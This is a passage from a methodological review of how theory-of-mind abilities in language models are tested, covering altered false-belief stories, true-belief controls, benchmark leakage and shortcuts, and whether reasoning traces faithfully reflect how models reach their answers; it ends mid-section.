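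In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. In separate versions, Ullman made both containers transparent, put the cat *on* them instead of *in* them, had Mark phone John about the move, or asked what Mark himself thinks. When the sentence to complete was about where John or Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of at least 94% in every version, even for Mark, who had moved the cat. When the sentence was about where he will look, the basket was still the most likely answer, but its probability ranged from 54% to 94%.

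The wrong-place and famous-test rules in the prediction table fit these errors better than the first-place rule does. Ullman's cat stories mention the box before the basket, so the first-place rule would have given "box".

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we conclude that it has not learned to multiply, however good its average is. The comparison is fair when the failures are systematic, as they were here, but a single failure can be an accident of formatting. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported one more error on the transparent bag, which he later traced to a double space in the prompt. GPT-3.5 favoured "chocolate" at 53% with the extra space and "popcorn" at 58% without it.

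### Ten ways to alter a story

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) systematically extended Ullman's handful of altered stories. They wrote seven basic scenarios by hand and altered each in up to ten ways, five of them taken from Ullman. They then used templates to produce 16 questions for each story, 1,088 in all. Besides the false belief, the questions cover the real state of the world, a character who knows the truth and a character who finds the container open. The templates also swap the correct answers around.

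Nickel and colleagues tested six open models, once asking for a direct answer and once asking them to write down the character's belief after each sentence. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the false-belief questions.

| Alteration | What changes | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| Transparent container | The character can see inside | 38.9 | 43.5 |
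| Preposition | The object is on the box instead of in it | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| Uninformative label | The character cannot read the label | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| Late label | The character filled or labelled the container herself | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| Another person's belief | The question is about a different character | 71.5 | 77.1 |
| Automatic change | Green mangos ripen and turn red without the character knowing that they do | 55.7 | 43.6 |
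| Unrelated information | The story mentions other objects nearby | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Past pattern | The bag has always held sweets | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| Sentiment | The character infers a gift from what her parents know she likes | 37.6 | 25.5 |
| All stories together | | 49.9 | 53.8 |

Written steps raised accuracy by 22 points on the standard stories but by only 4 on the whole set. The steps may mostly have repeated the standard solution, though the altered stories may also be harder. The lowest scores are more informative. Guessing between two answers gives about 50%, so a model that scores 25% is systematically giving the wrong answer, as the shortcuts in the prediction table would. Adding unrelated information, the alteration most like Tom watering the plant, did little harm to accuracy.

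The scores for single models are uncertain because each is based on about 14 questions or fewer. Llama 3 70B scored 57.1% on transparent containers with written steps, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 79%. Nickel and colleagues call a model's theory of mind robust if it scores above 50% on all ten alterations, and no model did. But that threshold is low for any single alteration, since random guessing between two answers has a 40% chance of getting more than half of 14 questions right.

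The models are also old. Llama 2, Vicuna, Mixtral, Yi, Llama 3 and DBRX date from 2023 and 2024. Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not control the format of the traces. Their list of alterations is therefore more useful today than their scores. Among the models they tested, correct steps tended to go with correct answers, but this correlation does not show which caused which.

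Newer models do better on short stories. The four reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested in 2025 had no trouble with first-order Sally-Anne stories but did much worse on stories with alterations like Ullman's. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that frontier models often pass short false-belief tests but still do worse than people on longer ones.

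Yi and colleagues investigated why models fail these stories. A model might misread the events, lose track of where things are, or fail to infer what a character believes. They had a model translate each story into a formal list of actions, and a program then computed the state of the world after every step. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this record, its score rose from 58.6% to 88.6% on stories with several characters and from 40.5% to 79.3% on conversations. Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail such tests mainly because they parse the text and track the state of the world poorly. This conclusion may be too strong, because the program also records what each character has seen and heard, and working that out is a large part of perspective-taking. Still, the result is a good reason to keep test stories short, since a model that fails a five-sentence story has probably not lost track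 of where things are.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is itself well behind today's strongest models, so nobody should assume that a current model makes the same errors.

### Perfect on false beliefs, poor on true ones

A true-belief control is a matched story in which the character sees the change, so belief and reality agree. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found that some early reasoning models did much worse on these controls than on false-belief stories, even though the controls look easier. They used 600 questions from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi, which is a large set of Sally-Anne stories built from templates.

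| Model | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason | 76 | 58 | 34 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 36 | 36 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37 | 35.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97 | 49 | 46 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 59.5 | 36.5 |
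| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5 | 90 | 17.5 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, makes the pattern clearer. If every wrong answer names the other container, the column gives the rate at which a model names the old place when the character missed the move, minus the rate when she saw it. A model that always names the old place is right 100% of the time when she missed the move and 0% when she saw it, so it scores 0. A model that always names the real place also scores 0, and perfect perspective-taking scores 100. The measure is approximate because some wrong answers may name a third place.

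On this measure, o1-preview relied more than GPT-4o on what the character saw, but much less than its perfect false-belief score suggests. A simple prompt to reason brought GPT-4o almost level with it. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its score in the last column hardly changed. The longer reasoning made the model more likely to name the old place but no better at telling when that answer was right. Kim and colleagues write that true-belief accuracy gets worse as effort increases, which holds for o3-mini, but o1 improved from 37% to 49%.

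An investigator who used only false-belief stories would have concluded that o1-preview takes perspectives flawlessly. The controls contradict that conclusion for this model and test, unless the questions are flawed. No single shortcut fully explains the scores either, because the wrong-place and famous-test rules predict 0% on true-belief stories and o1-preview got 36%. It may have used a shortcut on some stories and reasoned from the character's perspective on others.

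### The same pattern in children

Children show the same asymmetry. Schidelko and Rakoczy describe how children begin to pass false-belief tasks at around 4, but start to fail true-belief tasks at the same age and pass them again only at 8 to 10. One explanation is that they use the seeing rule. In most true-belief stories, the character watches the object being moved, leaves and then comes back, so that the story parallels the false-belief version. She cannot see the object when she returns, so a child using the rule expects her to look in the wrong place.

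The other explanation is that the question is odd. Everyone has watched the object move, so the answer is obvious, and people usually ask what someone thinks only when that person might be mistaken. A child who understands this may suspect a trick. A language model could have learned the same expectation from human text. If so, its errors on true beliefs would come from how it interprets the question and would not show that it cannot track beliefs.

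Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged 4 to 7 and found that the difficulty disappeared when they changed the task. Their most useful version has one character with a true belief and another with a false belief. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) explains that this version is hard to pass with a simple rule, because naming the real place gets only the true-belief question right and the seeing rule gets only the false-belief question right. Children who had passed a false-belief screening test did well on it at every age. The psychologist William Fabricius disputes that reading, and Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge that the decisive analysis was formally exploratory.

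The design is easy to apply to Mara's story. Lena watches Tom move the key while Mara is out, then leaves, and she and Mara come back together. Lena should go to the jar and Mara to the drawer. Asking about Lena now makes sense because Mara is mistaken about where the key is.

### Could the test be at fault?

ToMi has known defects. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), Sclar, Kumar and colleagues gave 20 people a story in which Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard with an object in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and then Oliver moves the object. The official answer is that Ethan still thinks it is in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of answers agreed. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because pantries tend to be near kitchens, where Ethan was. Sclar and colleagues also corrected wrong official answers to some second-order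 questions, which other researchers had already reported. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) adds that ToMi does not clearly define what each character can perceive.

The stories may still have been unclear about who saw what, even though QwQ got 90% of the true-belief questions right. The right answer to those questions is always the object's real location, so a model that tends to name the real location would score well even on an unclear story. If a rewording leaves it uncertain whether Ethan was still in the yard, a model that assumes he had left will do better on false-belief questions and worse on true-belief ones, as o1-preview did. Misreading plain facts is a less likely cause, since all the models were nearly perfect on ToMi's factual questions.

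Human answers to the ParaphrasedToMi stories would settle whether ambiguity caused the asymmetry. Kim and colleagues collected human answers for a different test, BigToM, after noticing incoherent stories and errors in it. They had 510 people re-annotate 600 scenarios and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. GPT-4o scored 98.0% on those scenarios, and o1-preview scored 98.3%. The two tests differ in other ways, so these scores don't prove that ambiguity caused the asymmetry on ParaphrasedToMi. But until someone checks the ParaphrasedToMi stories in the same way, the 36% is weak evidence about o1-preview's abilities.

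### Word statistics in 41 models

Even small choices of wording can influence the answer. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured several of these effects in 41 open-weight models. They took 12 scenarios and varied four things in each: whether the character was present for the move, whether the last sentence used "thinks" or "looks for", which location the passage mentioned first, and which it mentioned most recently. This makes 16 versions of each scenario and 192 passages. For every passage they computed

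log *P*(start location) − log *P*(end location)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to that word as the next one. The difference should be positive when the character missed the move and negative when she saw it.

The character's knowledge made a statistically reliable difference in 14 of the 41 models after accounting for the order of mention and the verb. The best models were right on 74.5% of passages and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

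The word "thinks" shifted both models' and people's answers towards the start location, even when the character had seen the move. This may be because people often say "John thinks" when John may be wrong. The effect in people was in the middle of the models' range, so the statistics of language could in principle account for it. The effect of the character's knowledge was larger in people than in any of the models, so those statistics could not account for it.

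Trott and colleagues studied next-word probabilities in fairly small models and left out closed frontier systems, so their results are weak evidence of what a reasoning model does after a long trace. They still matter for story design. If the false-belief version asks what Mara thinks and the control asks where she will look, the verb alone could shift the answers. Humans also scored below 100% on such passages, so an imperfect score need not mean a lack of theory of mind.

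### Checking for leaked items

*Leakage* means that test items, or close copies, were in a model's training data. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included earlier theory-of-mind tasks. Ullman expected the altered stories to end up in training data too, and apologised to future researchers in a footnote for publishing them.

The best protection against leakage is to write new stories and keep them off the public web. Nickel and colleagues plan to release their dataset only through controlled access. Changing the names in a published story is not enough, because a model can recognise "someone leaves, someone else moves the object" whatever the object is. An investigator can also pair each published story with a new one that has the same structure in an unfamiliar setting. A model that does well only on the published stories is probably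 recalling them. The investigator can also give the model the first half of a published story and prompt it to continue. A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence of leakage, but a different continuation does little to rule it out.

New test stories can still contain shortcuts. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), ToMi's creators introduced it in 2019 after exposing exploitable patterns in earlier tests. But Zhong and colleagues found that two rules based on words such as "really" and "beginning" reach 75% accuracy overall on ToMi without tracking anyone's beliefs. Belief questions therefore need a separate score. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 got only 46% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, although its overall score was much higher.

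Zhong and colleagues offer a cheap way to look for such rules. They show a language model a sample of questions with their answers, ask it to suggest shortcuts, write each suggestion as a short program and run it on questions outside the sample. They flag a rule if

*A*(*h*) − *A*₀ ≥ 0.2

where *A*(*h*) is the rule's accuracy and *A*₀ is the accuracy of guessing or of always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher. The gain must also be statistically significant. Four of the eight test sets they examined had serious shortcuts. On Hi-ToM, a single rule was right 95% of the time: name the object's location at the moment when the outermost character, the one whose thoughts the question asks about first, leaves the scene.

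Someone should still read the rules the procedure flags. For a question about Mara alone, the Hi-ToM rule gives the last place she saw the key. Perspective-taking gives the same answer unless she learns more later. The rule is a clear shortcut only when the question also asks about other people's thoughts. Adding stories in which someone tells Mara about the move, or she can see the key when she returns, would separate the rule from perspective-taking.

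### Checking for ambiguous stories

Before testing any model, the investigator should give every story to people and drop or rewrite any they disagree on. Kim and colleagues required 90% agreement, which is a sensible threshold. Many disagreements will concern what a character can see or where a container stands, and one extra sentence can often settle them, such as "The jar is on the table, facing the door." The story of Adu's flower lacked such a sentence. Stories that leave the reader to infer what a character sees are also worth testing, but as a separate group, since a model may fail them because it can't work out the room's layout.

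Each question should go to the model in a fresh conversation. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, a research review, reports that children did much better on true-belief tasks when these came before false-belief tasks. Earlier questions could influence a model in a similar way.

Scoring can also create errors. Sclar and colleagues found that one model often named a room when the answer key accepted only containers, and Kim and colleagues found that reasoning models scored much lower without extra instructions about answer format. Listing the permitted answers avoids these errors, as long as their order varies. Running each story several times, with trivial changes in spacing and layout, shows whether a result depends on something like Ullman's double space.

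Finally, the investigator should count a matched pair of stories as correct only if the model answers both correctly. A model that always answers "drawer" then gets no credit for pairs in which the right answer changes. If a model gets 90% of the original stories and 70% of the altered ones right, it may have solved as few as 60% of the pairs or as many as 70%.

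## Comparing answers with and without a trace, and with right and wrong traces

If investigators have stories on which shortcuts fail, they can learn something about a trace without editing its text. They can turn the trace off, or make it longer or shorter, and see whether the answers change. They can also sort traces into right and wrong ones and check whether right answers tend to come with right traces. Neither method can show that a written strategy produced an answer, but turning the trace off can show that the model did not need to write one.

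### Switching the trace off

Suppose a model with its thinking off answers "drawer" in Mara's original story and "jar" in the version where she watches the move and then leaves. It evidently can tell the two stories apart without writing anything. With thinking on, it may still take its answer from the trace, just as someone who can add 17 and 25 mentally may read the sum off a sheet of paper if it is already there. Claude's perfect scores on the Sally-Anne stories of de Haan and colleagues, with thinking on and off, don't show whether it takes its answers from the trace when thinking is on.

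If the model instead answers "drawer" for both stories without a trace but gets both right with one, then having a trace helped, though perhaps only because it allowed extra computation.

Similar behaviour in both modes can also hide an effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources. All four responded to specious numbers much as they did to plausible methods, whether thinking was on or off, so the weakness does not originate in the trace. But thinking changed how much a source's presentation mattered. In Qwen3 32B, it widened the measured gap between plausible and minimal presentation from 0.11 to 0.24.

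An average over several kinds of question can hide opposite effects. In the persuasion scenarios of *PerSo* (2026), thinking raised the largest Qwen-3.5 model's accuracy on questions about emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but lowered a smaller version's accuracy on questions about intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. Questions about where Mara will look and how she will feel when she finds the drawer empty therefore need separate scores.

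Turning thinking off may not work completely, either, since a model may move its reasoning into the reply. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) examines what models write before their answers in no-thinking mode. One of its measures is the share of outputs with no such text. An investigator should check this share before treating a set of answers as answers without a trace.

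### When more reasoning goes with lower scores

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones. They used three tests: Hi-ToM, which nests beliefs up to the fourth order; ToMATO, which uses conversations and goes up to the second order; and ToMBench, which also covers desires, emotions and intentions. Each cell below gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

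| Comparison | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 0.607, 0.747 | 0.822, 0.817 | 0.797, 0.818 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 0.607, 0.547 | 0.822, 0.792 | 0.797, 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.694, 0.549 | 0.782, 0.749 | 0.763, 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 0.558, 0.481 | 0.705, 0.648 | 0.674, 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 0.586, 0.680 | 0.732, 0.714 | 0.754, 0.775 |

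Scores are higher with reasoning in every ToMBench comparison, lower in every ToMATO comparison and mixed on Hi-ToM. Only the two Qwen rows compare the same model with and without a trace. In the other rows, the models also differ in training. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method matters more now than the ranking.

Comparing Qwen3-32B's answers question by question also reveals differences that overall accuracy does not. On fourth-order questions, its accuracy was 0.404 with thinking off and 0.446 with it on. It answered 49 questions correctly only with thinking, 39 only without it, and 58 both ways. The published percentages imply 240 questions, so switching modes changed whether the answer was right on more than a third of them.

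Some of those changes may be noise. Gong and colleagues report a score of 0.586 for Qwen3-32B on Hi-ToM without thinking in their main comparison, but 0.525 for the same model as the baseline of a later experiment. An investigator should run each mode at least twice and count the answers that change between runs in the same mode. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that thinking has an effect.

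Gong and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 0.838 at the lowest effort setting to 0.693 at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference. Gong and colleagues call the drop on Hi-ToM a "slow thinking collapse". They suggest that errors accumulate over long reasoning because a model has few intermediate results to check in theory of mind, unlike in mathematics. The model may also drift from the character's perspective and replace a correct first answer.

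Changing o3's effort setting gives stronger evidence that reasoning affects answers than the observation that wrong answers have longer traces. Harder questions may cause both longer traces and more errors, and DeepSeek-R1's longest wrong responses did come mainly from the higher-order questions. Changing the effort setting keeps the questions the same, so if o3 does worse when it reasons more, its reasoning must be affecting some of its answers. A harmful effect would show this as well as a helpful one, but neither would show which sentences in the trace mattered.

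A simpler possible explanation is that the output limit may have cut off many of the incorrect traces before they reached an answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. R1's errors on Hi-ToM peaked at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about where the limit falls at four to five characters per token. If the limit also counted o3's hidden reasoning, it could have cut off more answers at high effort than at low effort.

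Their attempts to fix the problem also fit this explanation. One forced an answer by stopping the model's thinking at a set number of tokens and inserting the marker that ends it. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on Hi-ToM from 0.481 to 0.706. Qwen3-32B did best when stopped at 2,000 tokens, just below the general limit. Another attempt ended the thinking when the model was about to write "wait" for the third time, on the theory that repeated reconsideration is unproductive. This raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs from 0.571 to 0.701, but Qwen3-32B's only from 0.680 to 0.682. These gains could come from preventing harmful reconsideration or from getting an answer at all. Reporting the share of unfinished responses and repeating the test with a much higher limit would help show which.

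More reasoning effort lowers scores on some tests but not all. Kim and colleagues found that o3-mini's accuracy on MMToM-QA, which asks about people's beliefs and goals, rose from 55.0% at low effort to 71.5% at high effort. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the cause of the slow-thinking collapse a topic for further research, which seems right.

Short reasoning may also help models that normally do none. When Gong and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step, its Hi-ToM accuracy rose from 0.665 to 0.723. But in the main comparison, V3 scored 0.694 without that prompt, so about half the gain could be variation between experiments.

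### Removing the answer options

Each Hi-ToM question comes with 15 answer options. Gong and colleagues removed them, so a model had to name the container itself. R1's accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.691. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.481 to 0.629 with thinking on, but fell from 0.557 to 0.510 with thinking off.

They attribute this to option matching, in which a reasoning model that can see the options picks a likely one and then searches the story for something to justify it, instead of working forward from the events. In an example from the paper, the trace jumps between the options when the model can see them and follows the story in order when it can't.

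This matters for faithfulness because a model that starts from the answer "drawer" will easily produce the supporting fact that Mara did not see the move. That fact would be true and relevant, but it would appear in the trace after the answer. Reading the trace can help in this case, though, because someone coding it sentence by sentence could record whether the options or the events came first.

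The scores are weaker evidence for option matching than the example is. Discussing 15 containers makes a trace longer, so removing the options may have raised scores by letting more traces finish. Hi-ToM scores also improved when Gong and colleagues hid the options until the thinking had ended, but they combined this with the rule about "wait", so the result does not isolate the effect of the options.

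Hiding the options did not help on ToMATO and ToMBench. One ToMBench question asks why a girl smiles at another girl, and a model that does not see the options can give a sensible reason that is not among them. Mara's story does not have this problem because it names every possible answer. An investigator can ask the question with and without options and check whether the answer and the order of the reasoning stay the same.

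### Training that shortens the trace

Training can shorten traces much more than an effort setting does. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 questions, most of them in the style of Hi-ToM and none above the third order. Their reinforcement learning rewarded a correct answer and the required layout, with reasoning before the answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

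The 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces became 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. On one fourth-order question, the smallest model's whole trace was "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions. It gave the same answer as a 7-billion-parameter model whose trace recorded each character entering and leaving the room. The smallest model's accuracy on fourth-order questions had risen from 23.83% to 85.83%.

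If a trace contains no facts, the model must have answered directly from the story, at least for that question, using whatever rule it had learned. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The two 7-billion-parameter models did not show it, and their traces stayed about the same length.

Lu and colleagues then trained the same models on correct answers alone, with no reasoning at all. The table gives accuracy on Hi-ToM.

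| Model size | Before training (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Answers alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 30.33 | 70.83 | 81.00 |
| 1.5 billion | 40.67 | 79.17 | 80.50 |
| 3 billion | 39.17 | 81.17 | 87.00 |
| 7 billion | 52.17 | 83.33 | 87.33 |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 40.67 | 84.50 | 86.50 |

Training on answers did better at every size, although it reduced the models' scores on a mathematics test to almost nothing. A high score on Hi-ToM is therefore no evidence that a model reasoned in writing about anyone's beliefs. The 7-billion-parameter models that wrote traces may still have used them, since the models trained on answers are different models and may solve the questions in a different way.

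Zhong and colleagues reached a different result when they trained both versions with reinforcement learning, including the one that had to answer directly. They conclude that this kind of training must include reasoning to be effective for theory of mind. The results may conflict because supervised training shows the model the right answer to every question, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the answers the model tries. If so, whether a model needs a trace depends partly on how it learned the task.

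What the models learned also seems narrow. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of three test sets, producing seven models. All seven wrote their reasoning before answering. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories that none had trained on, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. The original model, before this training, scored 59.2% when prompted to reason.

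The skill did not even carry over to a different type of question about the same material. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave. Training on its two-choice questions about false beliefs raised accuracy on those questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when the trained model had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%. If it had learned to work out who knows what, its lists should have improved too.

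A model trained on first-, second- and third-order Hi-ToM questions did better at higher orders, scoring 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those three and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data. The untrained model did worse at higher orders, as people would. Lu and colleagues treat the fourth-order score as generalisation, but Sarangi and Salam consider it a sign that the model exploits patterns in the templates. The second interpretation is more convincing, because Zhong and colleagues found that a single rule correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions.

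### Traces that help another model

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the story, the question, and a trace from the long-context 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.83%. When they removed the last sentence of the trace, which usually states the answer, accuracy was still 77.33%. Traces from the 3-billion-parameter model raised accuracy to 76.17%, or to 55.83% without the last sentence.

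The traces contain useful information, and for the larger model about three quarters of the gain remains when the conclusion is removed. But removing the last sentence does not always remove the answer. In one trace that Lu and colleagues print, a tomato starts out in a red envelope, and the statement that Ella thinks it is there appears several times before the end. A reader could score well by picking the container that the trace most often connects with the right character. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what exactly the traces transfer.

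This experiment shows what a reader can get from a trace. Even a perfect version would not measure faithfulness, which concerns how the model that wrote the trace got its answer. Suppose a model always names the first container but attributes its answer to Mara's absence. GPT-4o-mini could read that explanation and correctly answer "drawer", even though the explanation misdescribes how the first model got its answer.

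A faithful trace can also be useless. "I chose the first container in the story" would be an accurate report from that model, but it would mislead any reader who applied the rule to the version in which Mara watches the move. Whether a trace helps another model therefore doesn't show whether it is faithful.

### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

One way to test whether right answers go with right traces is to have a language model score the traces. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate traces on fourth-order questions for coherence and agreement with the story, on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Across the models, higher trace scores did not mean more correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest trace score, 0.826, but answered only 58.67% of the questions correctly, while the trained long-context model scored 0.717 and answered 94.5% correctly.

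Nickel and colleagues devised a stricter method, in which they wrote down what the character believes after every sentence of each story in their set of standard and altered false-belief tasks. In one story, Esther finds a closed paper bag of sweets labelled "vegetables". Her belief about the contents is "unknown" through the first four sentences and becomes "vegetables" in the fifth, when she reads the label. Where a sentence allows more than one reading, they list every acceptable belief.

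The models had to fill in the same kind of list before answering. A list counts as correct if its entries match the annotation in order and it ends with the right belief. It may skip repeated entries but not a change of belief. In the version where Mara watches Tom move the key, the annotation would be "drawer" until the move and "jar" afterwards. A list with just "drawer, jar" would be correct, but one with "drawer" throughout would not.

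In Mara's original story, her belief never changes after she puts the key away. A model that always names the first container would write "drawer" after each sentence and get every entry right. Scoring the steps therefore helps only with stories in which the character's belief changes or a shortcut would produce a wrong entry at some step.

Nickel and colleagues measured the link between right lists and right answers with the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables:

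φ = (*n*₁₁*n*₀₀ − *n*₁₀*n*₀₁) / √(*n*₁·*n*₀·*n*·₁*n*·₀)

Here *n*₁₁ is the number of items with both the trace and the answer right, *n*₁₀ the number with only the trace right, *n*₀₁ the number with only the answer right, and *n*₀₀ the number with neither right. The four totals under the root are the numbers of right traces, wrong traces, right answers and wrong answers. Phi is 1 if traces and answers are always right or wrong together, and 0 if there is no association.

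| Model | Phi |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.549 |
| DBRX | 0.489 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.429 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.342 |
| Yi 34B | 0.306 |

Nickel and colleagues call a model faithful if phi is at least 0.4 and statistically significant. All six values are significant, but those for Vicuna and Yi are below 0.4. The researchers conclude that the models are "mostly faithful" and that other influences are present. They also conclude that a high correlation suggests the steps contribute causally to the answer.

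The method almost guarantees some correlation, because a correct list has to end with the character's final belief, which is also the answer to the question. Even a model whose answers only roughly matched its lists would show a correlation well above zero.

Phi also does not distinguish between two kinds of mismatch. If the list is right and the answer is wrong, the model did not follow its own steps, but if the list is wrong and the answer is right, it may have followed them. Lu and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle after Ava has left. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote that the story does not mention the pumpkin being moved, so Emily would expect Ava to look in the basket. The claim about the story is false, but "basket" follows from it and is the right answer.

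The size of phi also depends on the overall success rates. If half of a model's traces and 80% of its answers are right, phi cannot exceed 0.5, even if every right trace comes with a right answer. If every trace is right, phi is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Phi is therefore of little use for a strong model on easy stories.

Reading only the traces that end in wrong answers avoids these calculations but leaves nothing to compare those traces with. Gong and colleagues inspected wrong answers by hand and found five common kinds of error, such as updating a character's belief after he has left the room. Without checking the right answers in a similar way, nobody can tell whether those errors caused the failures or are just as common in traces that reach the right answer.

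### How difficulty can produce the correlation

A larger problem is that some stories are harder than others. Suppose a model's traces and answers don't influence each other. The model gets 90% of traces and 90% of answers right on 100 easy items, and 20% of each right on 100 hard ones.

| Items | Both right | Trace only | Answer only | Neither | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
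| Hard | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| All together | 85 | 25 | 25 | 65 | 0.495 |

Phi is zero among the easy items, because 81 × 1 equals 9 × 9, and among the hard ones, because 4 × 64 equals 16 × 16. In the pooled row, phi is (85 × 65 − 25 × 25) / (110 × 90), or 0.495. This passes the 0.4 threshold and is higher than phi for four of the six models, although within each group a right answer is no more likely when the trace is right. Right traces go with right answers in the pooled row only because an item with a right trace is probably easy.

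The stories used by Nickel and colleagues differ in difficulty. With written steps, Llama 3 70B got every standard false-belief question right but only 40% of those where the object was on a container instead of in it. The pooled phi values could therefore reflect difficulty, an effect of the steps on the answers, or both.

Nickel and colleagues also checked for what they call a placebo effect, in which asking for written steps improves answers just by changing the format, regardless of the steps' content. They compared accuracy with and without written steps, separately for tasks where the steps were right and tasks where they were wrong. Five models improved substantially only where the steps were right. The exception was Mixtral, whose answers improved even when its steps were wrong.

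This is decent evidence that the format alone did not help the other five, but it does not show that the content of the steps did. Suppose that, on one attempt, the model misreads Mara's story as saying that Tom moved the key before she left. The misreading would make both the list and the answer wrong, even if the answer did not depend on the list. On an attempt without the misreading, both would be right. The improvement would then appear only alongside right steps, just as it would if the answer depended on them.

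An investigator can remove the effect of difficulty by calculating phi within groups of similar stories, but Nickel and colleagues' set has too few questions per alteration for that. A better design keeps difficulty constant by running the same story many times, with some randomness in the output, and checking whether the runs with right traces are the ones with right answers. A misreading on a particular run could still make both the trace and the answer wrong. To rule that out, the investigator has to change the trace itself and keep the story the same.

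## Editing the trace to see whether the answer follows

An investigator can test whether an answer depends on a statement in the reasoning trace by changing the statement but not the story, and checking whether the answer changes. The investigator has to insert the altered text as the model's own earlier reasoning, which usually requires downloadable weights. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that services offering the leading proprietary models do not allow this. Most such tests have therefore used open models, many of them small. Far more of the tests have used mathematics, general knowledge, code and artificial puzzles than stories about beliefs.

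### The procedure

Suppose a model answers "drawer" after writing: "Mara put the key in the drawer and left. Mara did not see the move. So she will look in the drawer." The test then has six steps:

1. Keep the story and the question exactly as they were.
2. Change "Mara did not see the move" to "Mara saw the move".
3. Delete everything after the edited sentence, including the conclusion.
4. Let the model continue reasoning and then answer, or end the reasoning there and make it answer at once.
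5. Do the same with a control edit that only rewords the sentence, such as "Mara missed the move".
6. Repeat each version many times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answer is "jar".

The effect of the edit is

*P*(jar | "Mara saw the move") − *P*(jar | "Mara missed the move")

If the model answers "jar" on 60% of runs after the first edit and 5% after the second, the effect is 55 percentage points. Without the second edit as a control, the investigator could not tell how many of the switches came from interrupting the trace and regenerating the rest.

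It is also worth testing the reverse edit in the version where Mara watches the move and then leaves. Changing "Mara saw the move" to "Mara did not see the move" should change the model's answer from "jar" to "drawer". A model that names the key's real location whenever something disturbs its trace would pass the original test but fail this one.

The choice in step 4 affects what the test measures. Having the model answer immediately shows how the edited statement affects the answer without further reasoning. Letting the model continue the trace also shows how the edit affects later reasoning, but gives the model a chance to correct it.

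### Measuring a change that does not flip the answer

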